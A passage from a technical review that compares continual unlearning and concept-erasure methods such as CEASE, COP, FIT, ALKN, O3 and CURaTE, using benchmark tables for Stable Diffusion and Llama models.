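CEASE (Continual Erasure via Adaptive Subspace Editing) builds on SPEED's closed-form edit, which already leaves the outputs for retained concepts nearly unchanged. CEASE's first constraint extends this protection to the anchor by requiring every edit to satisfy $\Delta_i c_*=0$, so redirecting another celebrity to "person" no longer changes the output for "person". SPEED already imposes the same condition for the empty prompt, so CEASE only has to add the anchor's vector.

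The second constraint keeps new edits away from the output directions that earlier edits used. CEASE adds up the earlier changes to each value matrix and finds the main output directions $U$ of the sum. If the earlier edits already have a substantial effect on the current target, CEASE removes these directions from the new edit $\tilde\Delta_i$:

$$\Delta_i=(I-UU^T)\,\tilde\Delta_i$$

The sum is the same size after 100 edits as after one, so storage doesn't grow.

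However, this constraint can keep a target from reaching its anchor. Suppose that "person" and two celebrities have perpendicular outputs $v_*$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1. The first edit moves the first celebrity by $v_*-v_1$. If the second edit has to be perpendicular to that, the second celebrity's output ends up at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_*+v_1)$$

which is halfway between "person" and the first celebrity's old output. This is a good reason to apply the constraint only when earlier edits interfere.

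Wu and colleagues tested each constraint alone over 100 celebrity edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Version | Erased faces recognised | Retained faces recognised | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
| SPEED with the output constraint | 1.5% | 63.7% | 25.5 |
| SPEED with the anchor constraint | 3.5% | 65.2% | 26.2 |
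| CEASE (both) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

The anchor constraint accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the output constraint raises retention by only 0.7 points. CEASE takes about 13 seconds per request, while methods that train the model take minutes. The two constraints account for only about 2% of CEASE's editing time.

Before editing, CLIP recognised 80.2% of the objects and characters to be erased and 78.6% of those to be retained. After 100 edits, it recognised 11.8% and 71.0%. SPEED erased more but retained less, with rates of 5.7% and 66.2%.

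CEASE was less selective with styles. Over 100 edits, the CLIP score fell from 28.3 to 23.4 for erased styles and about half as much, from 28.2 to 25.7, for retained ones. Wu and colleagues claim that CEASE reduced FID on ordinary captions by 73% relative to the strongest earlier method in this test. That figure matches a comparison of CEASE's FID of 50.3 with SPEED's 188.8. Sculpting Memory had a better FID than CEASE, at 42.5, but preserved the retained styles less well.

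On Stable Diffusion 2.1, plain SPEED was better than CEASE at both erasing and retaining celebrities. After 100 edits, the model edited with CEASE produced recognisable faces for 34.2% of erased celebrities and 69.6% of retained ones, compared with 12.2% and 72.0% for SPEED. CEASE had better image quality on ordinary captions, with an FID of 38.2 against 41.9. CEASE's advantage in the first test therefore doesn't fully carry over to a model with a different text encoder.

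### Gradient projection over 12 and 100 requests

Gradient projection succeeded over 12 requests but not in the 100-edit tests by Wu and colleagues, although both groups added it to Concept Ablation. The next table compares Concept Ablation with and without projection after 100 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Targets | Retained concepts, without projection | Retained concepts, with projection | Ordinary captions, CLIP score without / with |
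|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.0% recognised | 0.0% recognised | 24.3 / 14.2 |
| Objects and characters | 2.5% recognised | 0.5% recognised | 19.1 / 14.2 |
| Styles | CLIP score 20.2 | CLIP score 14.7 | 23.0 / 23.6 |

The reversal probably isn't mainly due to the change of task. Projection also helped in the six-celebrity test by Lee and colleagues, and in the longer test it failed to protect retained objects, styles and celebrities.

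The length of the request sequence better explains the loss of retained celebrities. Concept Ablation lost them all with or without projection, so 100 edits may be too many for either version. Projection protects only concepts that resemble the current target. It has no equivalent of CEASE's anchor constraint, and it does not stop small changes to unrelated prompts from adding up.

But length doesn't explain why projection left the model so much worse at ordinary captions than Concept Ablation alone after 100 celebrity edits. The settings might, since the run with projection took 2,000 steps per celebrity and the run without it took 100. In the control by Lee and colleagues that stopped at 99% unlearning accuracy, six style erasures without projection took an average of 350 steps each. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the learning rate in the 100-celebrity run with projection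 was 50 times lower before the software rescaled it. Still, neither run with projection shows whether 2,000 steps were necessary.

The style results only partly fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 steps per style, half as many as for celebrities, and projection did not lower the caption score on version 1.4. But on version 2.1, the score after 100 styles was 13.7 with projection and 25.5 without it. Projection also retained no celebrities on any of the three model versions, so a single failed run is unlikely to be the cause, but a poor setting shared by all three could be.

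The optimizer may also weaken the protection. Belieni and colleagues point out that Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each weight's update separately, so a gradient that satisfies $G'c=0$ can still produce a weight change that violates it. This might do little harm over a few hundred steps but more over 200,000, the total for 100 celebrities. A fair test would run both groups' settings on the same celebrities and measure retention after 12 requests and after 100.

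### Protecting earlier deletions in a language model

Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), the method Belieni and colleagues propose, also projects gradients, but the inputs it protects come from earlier deletions. For each linear layer, it keeps a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. This basis starts empty, and the method handles each request in the following way:

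1. Compute the gradient $G$ of the combined forget and retain loss.
2. Replace it with $\tilde G=G(I-VV^T)$ and update the weights. Repeat these first two steps until training ends.
3. Run the forget set through the edited model and record the inputs to each layer.
4. Subtract the part of these inputs that $V$ already covers, and find the main directions of the rest.
5. Add those directions to $V$, up to a fixed maximum number $r_{\max}$.

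COP also projects the gradient of the retain loss, so training to repair the model's general ability cannot undo protected deletions by changing how the model responds to their inputs.

The theorem behind COP concerns an example $z$ from request $i$. It assumes that all trainable weights belong to linear layers, that the basis only grows, and that every weight change satisfies $\Delta W V=0$ for the current basis. Every layer input that $z$ produces just after request $i$ must also lie in the space covered by the basis at that point. Then, for every later request $k$,

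$$f_{\theta_k}(z)=f_{\theta_i}(z)$$

where $f_\theta(z)$ is the model's output. This holds for steps of any size, but it also preserves mistakes. If request $i$ left part of an answer in place, later projected updates can't finish the job for that example.

Besides the gaps that the optimizer and the limited basis leave in the experiments, the token embeddings are trainable but unprotected.

Protecting directions also leaves fewer available for later edits. In the main experiments, each request could add up to 256 protected directions per layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left after eight requests, and no later request could change it. Similar requests can be blocked sooner, because a new text can't change a layer if its inputs to that layer already lie within the span of the protected directions, even if other directions are free.

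A lower maximum leaves more room but protects earlier deletions less fully. Belieni and colleagues found that raising the maximum to 256 improved general ability over five requests without making the deleted answers noticeably easier to extract. The model evidently still had enough room after five requests, but they tested no longer sequences, so the point where COP runs out of room is unknown.

The COP experiments used four unlearning objectives on Llama-3.2-3B. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model, and IDK trains the model to refuse. In RWKU, unlike in TOFU, the deleted knowledge comes from pre-training. Each table cell gives utility (higher is better) and then word overlap with the deleted answers (lower is better), both after five requests.

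| Objective | TOFU, without COP | TOFU, with COP | RWKU, without COP | RWKU, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.667 / 0.93 | – | 0.497 / 0.72 | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.224 / 0.07 | 0.566 / 0.38 | 0.366 / 0.02 | 0.485 / 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.456 / 0.21 | 0.571 / 0.33 | 0.603 / 0.12 | 0.605 / 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.554 / 0.36 | 0.600 / 0.38 | 0.620 / 0.13 | 0.720 / 0.15 |
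| IDK | 0.056 / 0.03 | 0.477 / 0.04 | 0.559 / 0.03 | 0.569 / 0.04 |

COP improved final utility in every pair, though the gain for NPO on RWKU was negligible. Some of the improvement came with weaker deletion, most clearly for gradient ascent. By contrast, COP gave SimNPO much higher utility on RWKU with nearly the same overlap. Utility on RWKU can exceed the original model's because the utility test partly uses questions that the retain term trains on.

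Small differences in this comparison may come from tuning, so final gains of a few hundredths are weak evidence that projection helped. COP changes nothing during the first request, when the basis is still empty. Yet after one TOFU request, NPO had a utility of 0.658 without COP and 0.614 with it, because Belieni and colleagues selected the settings for each version separately.

### Choosing a different edit for each request

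FIT, by Xu and colleagues, first tries to avoid unnecessary edits, then restricts the rest. It splits each new text into chunks and compares them with stored embeddings of earlier requests. If a chunk resembles an earlier one, FIT checks how much leaving it out changes the model's loss on the request. A large change means the chunk probably contains something new, such as "Bob" after an earlier request about "Alice", so FIT keeps it. If the change is small, FIT skips the chunk.

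The filter prevents repeated suppression of common words, but it could also skip private information. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the skipped text on a five-point scale, and the averages for four models ranged from 1.50 to 2.00. Xu and colleagues describe these scores as close to 1.0 and conclude that the filter is safe. A provider legally required to delete data might want stronger evidence.

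FIT then measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the text's embeddings. If the response is weak, it uses an aggressive method that trains the model on random labels. If the response is medium, it uses NPO, and if it is strong, it uses NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. To choose which layers to edit, FIT temporarily sets each layer's weights to zero and records how much the loss changes. It then trains only the quarter of the layers with the largest changes, or eight layers in a 32-layer model.

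ALKN, the method by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, also limits where each edit acts. It finds the weight change that training on the forget data would produce and subtracts it from the model. It uses masks to make different requests more likely to change different weights, and it weakens the edit where earlier requests have already acted. Belieni and colleagues object that edits to separate weights can still have overlapping effects, because every input passes through the whole network.

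The next table shows how the scores of FIT and ALKN changed over 300 requests on Llama-3-8B in the tests by Xu and colleagues. It also includes O3, an adapter method by Gao and colleagues. Each cell gives the forgetting score, then the retention score. A score of 1 means the edited model matches one that never learned the forget set.

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
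| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

O3 had the best scores after 60 requests, and FIT scored highest only in the second half of the sequence. FIT's scores fell early and then stayed nearly level, while the other two methods' scores kept falling. Gradient ascent with a retain term seemed useless after 60 requests but later recovered, perhaps because each request added more ordinary training on retained data. It didn't recover on Qwen3-14B, where its retention score fell from 0.85 after 60 requests to 0.44 after 300.

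FIT also preserved general skills well. After 300 requests, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on MMLU and 57.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 66.0% and 58.8% for the reference model. When FIT edited all layers instead of only selected ones, its forgetting score after 300 requests fell to 0.40 and its retention score to 0.48.

### Merging separate erasures

The developer can also erase each target from a fresh copy of the original model and then combine the copies. Lee and colleagues use TIES merging, which keeps only the largest weight changes in each copy and averages those changes. No edit starts from a model damaged by earlier edits, and the order of requests doesn't affect the average.

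The main technical risk is that averaging weakens the edits. If a weight changes by 0.12 in one of 12 copies and stays the same in the others, a plain average changes it by only 0.01. Erasure often has an abrupt threshold, so even a somewhat weakened edit may have no visible effect. A shared anchor can reduce this problem, because edits with the same anchor change the weights in similar ways and averaging preserves the changes they share.

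Over 12 requests, merging gave the best overall retention among the additions that don't use information about related concepts. With ESD on a sequence of celebrities in SDXL, it outperformed gradient projection, and combining the two worked better still. Wu and colleagues left merging out of their 100-edit tests, so we don't know whether it can keep that many erasures above their thresholds.

Each new request needs one ordinary erasure and another merge, but the developer has to store every edit separately. Keeping only the largest changes saves space. Storing the edits separately also makes a request easy to withdraw, since the developer can merge the remaining edits again. That would help with fraudulent requests, like the one based on forged documents that Google had to reverse.

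### Unchanged weights with an adapter or a filter

O3 freezes the language model and trains one LoRA adapter for all requests, with a loss term that pushes the updates for different requests toward perpendicular directions. A detector compares each new prompt with the deleted data. The more similar they are, the more strongly O3 applies the adapter. DyME and HyperErase also adjust an image generator's adapters to the prompt.

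CURaTE, by Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), needs no training after each request. As Belieni and colleagues describe it, the system stores the requests and uses a sentence-embedding model to compare them with each user's question. If the question is too similar to a stored request, the system refuses to answer. A new request can therefore take effect almost immediately, without changing the model's weights.

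The weak point of both methods is the comparison. A missed match gives the user the original model's answer, and a false match can block or distort a harmless one. False matches may also become more common as requests accumulate. Suppose that each stored request has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching a harmless question, independently of the others. With $N$ requests, the chance of at least one false match is

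$$1-0.999^N$$

This is about 10% for 100 requests and 63% for 1,000. Real requests overlap, so the increase would probably be slower. A stricter threshold would reduce it further but would also let through more questions about deleted content.

O3 showed both kinds of failure in tests by Belieni and colleagues. On TOFU, it preserved nearly all of the larger model's utility over five requests, but the model still predicted 91% of the words in the deleted answers correctly, compared with 99% before unlearning. On RWKU, O3 suppressed the deleted answers but lost most of its utility, possibly because the detector confused retained celebrities with deleted ones. Better tuning might have helped, since Belieni and colleagues reused the TOFU settings for RWKU.

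Results for O3 and ALKN vary widely between papers, as the next table shows. The scores come from papers that proposed competing methods. They measure different things on TOFU, RWKU and PCH, so only scores in the same row can be compared. The reference is the original model for TOFU and RWKU, while for PCH it is a model that never learned the forget set.

| Test | Reference | ALKN, retained utility | O3, retained utility |
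|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B, 5 requests | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.576 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B, 5 requests | 0.667 | 0.040 | 0.639 |
| RWKU, Llama-3.2-3B, 5 requests | 0.497 | 0.156 | 0.062 |
| PCH, Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PCH, Qwen3-14B, 300 requests | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues reported that ALKN kept 87% of a small Phi model's utility after five TOFU requests. Belieni and colleagues measured an almost total collapse in utility over the same number of requests, while Xu and colleagues found moderate losses after 300. The number of requests can't explain these differences. Poor tuning isn't an obvious explanation either, since Belieni and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths for ALKN. The models and request sizes differed, and a harmonic-mean utility score can exaggerate the damage. ALKN may be very sensitive to such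 details, which would be a drawback for a provider who can't retune it for every request.

A more basic objection is that anyone who obtains the unchanged weights can run them without O3's adapter or CURaTE's filter. This matters most for openly released models, and much less for services whose users can only send prompts. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either, since quantization and fine-tuning have restored content that earlier edits suppressed. But an attacker would still have to recover the content from an edited model, rather than just remove an adapter or filter.
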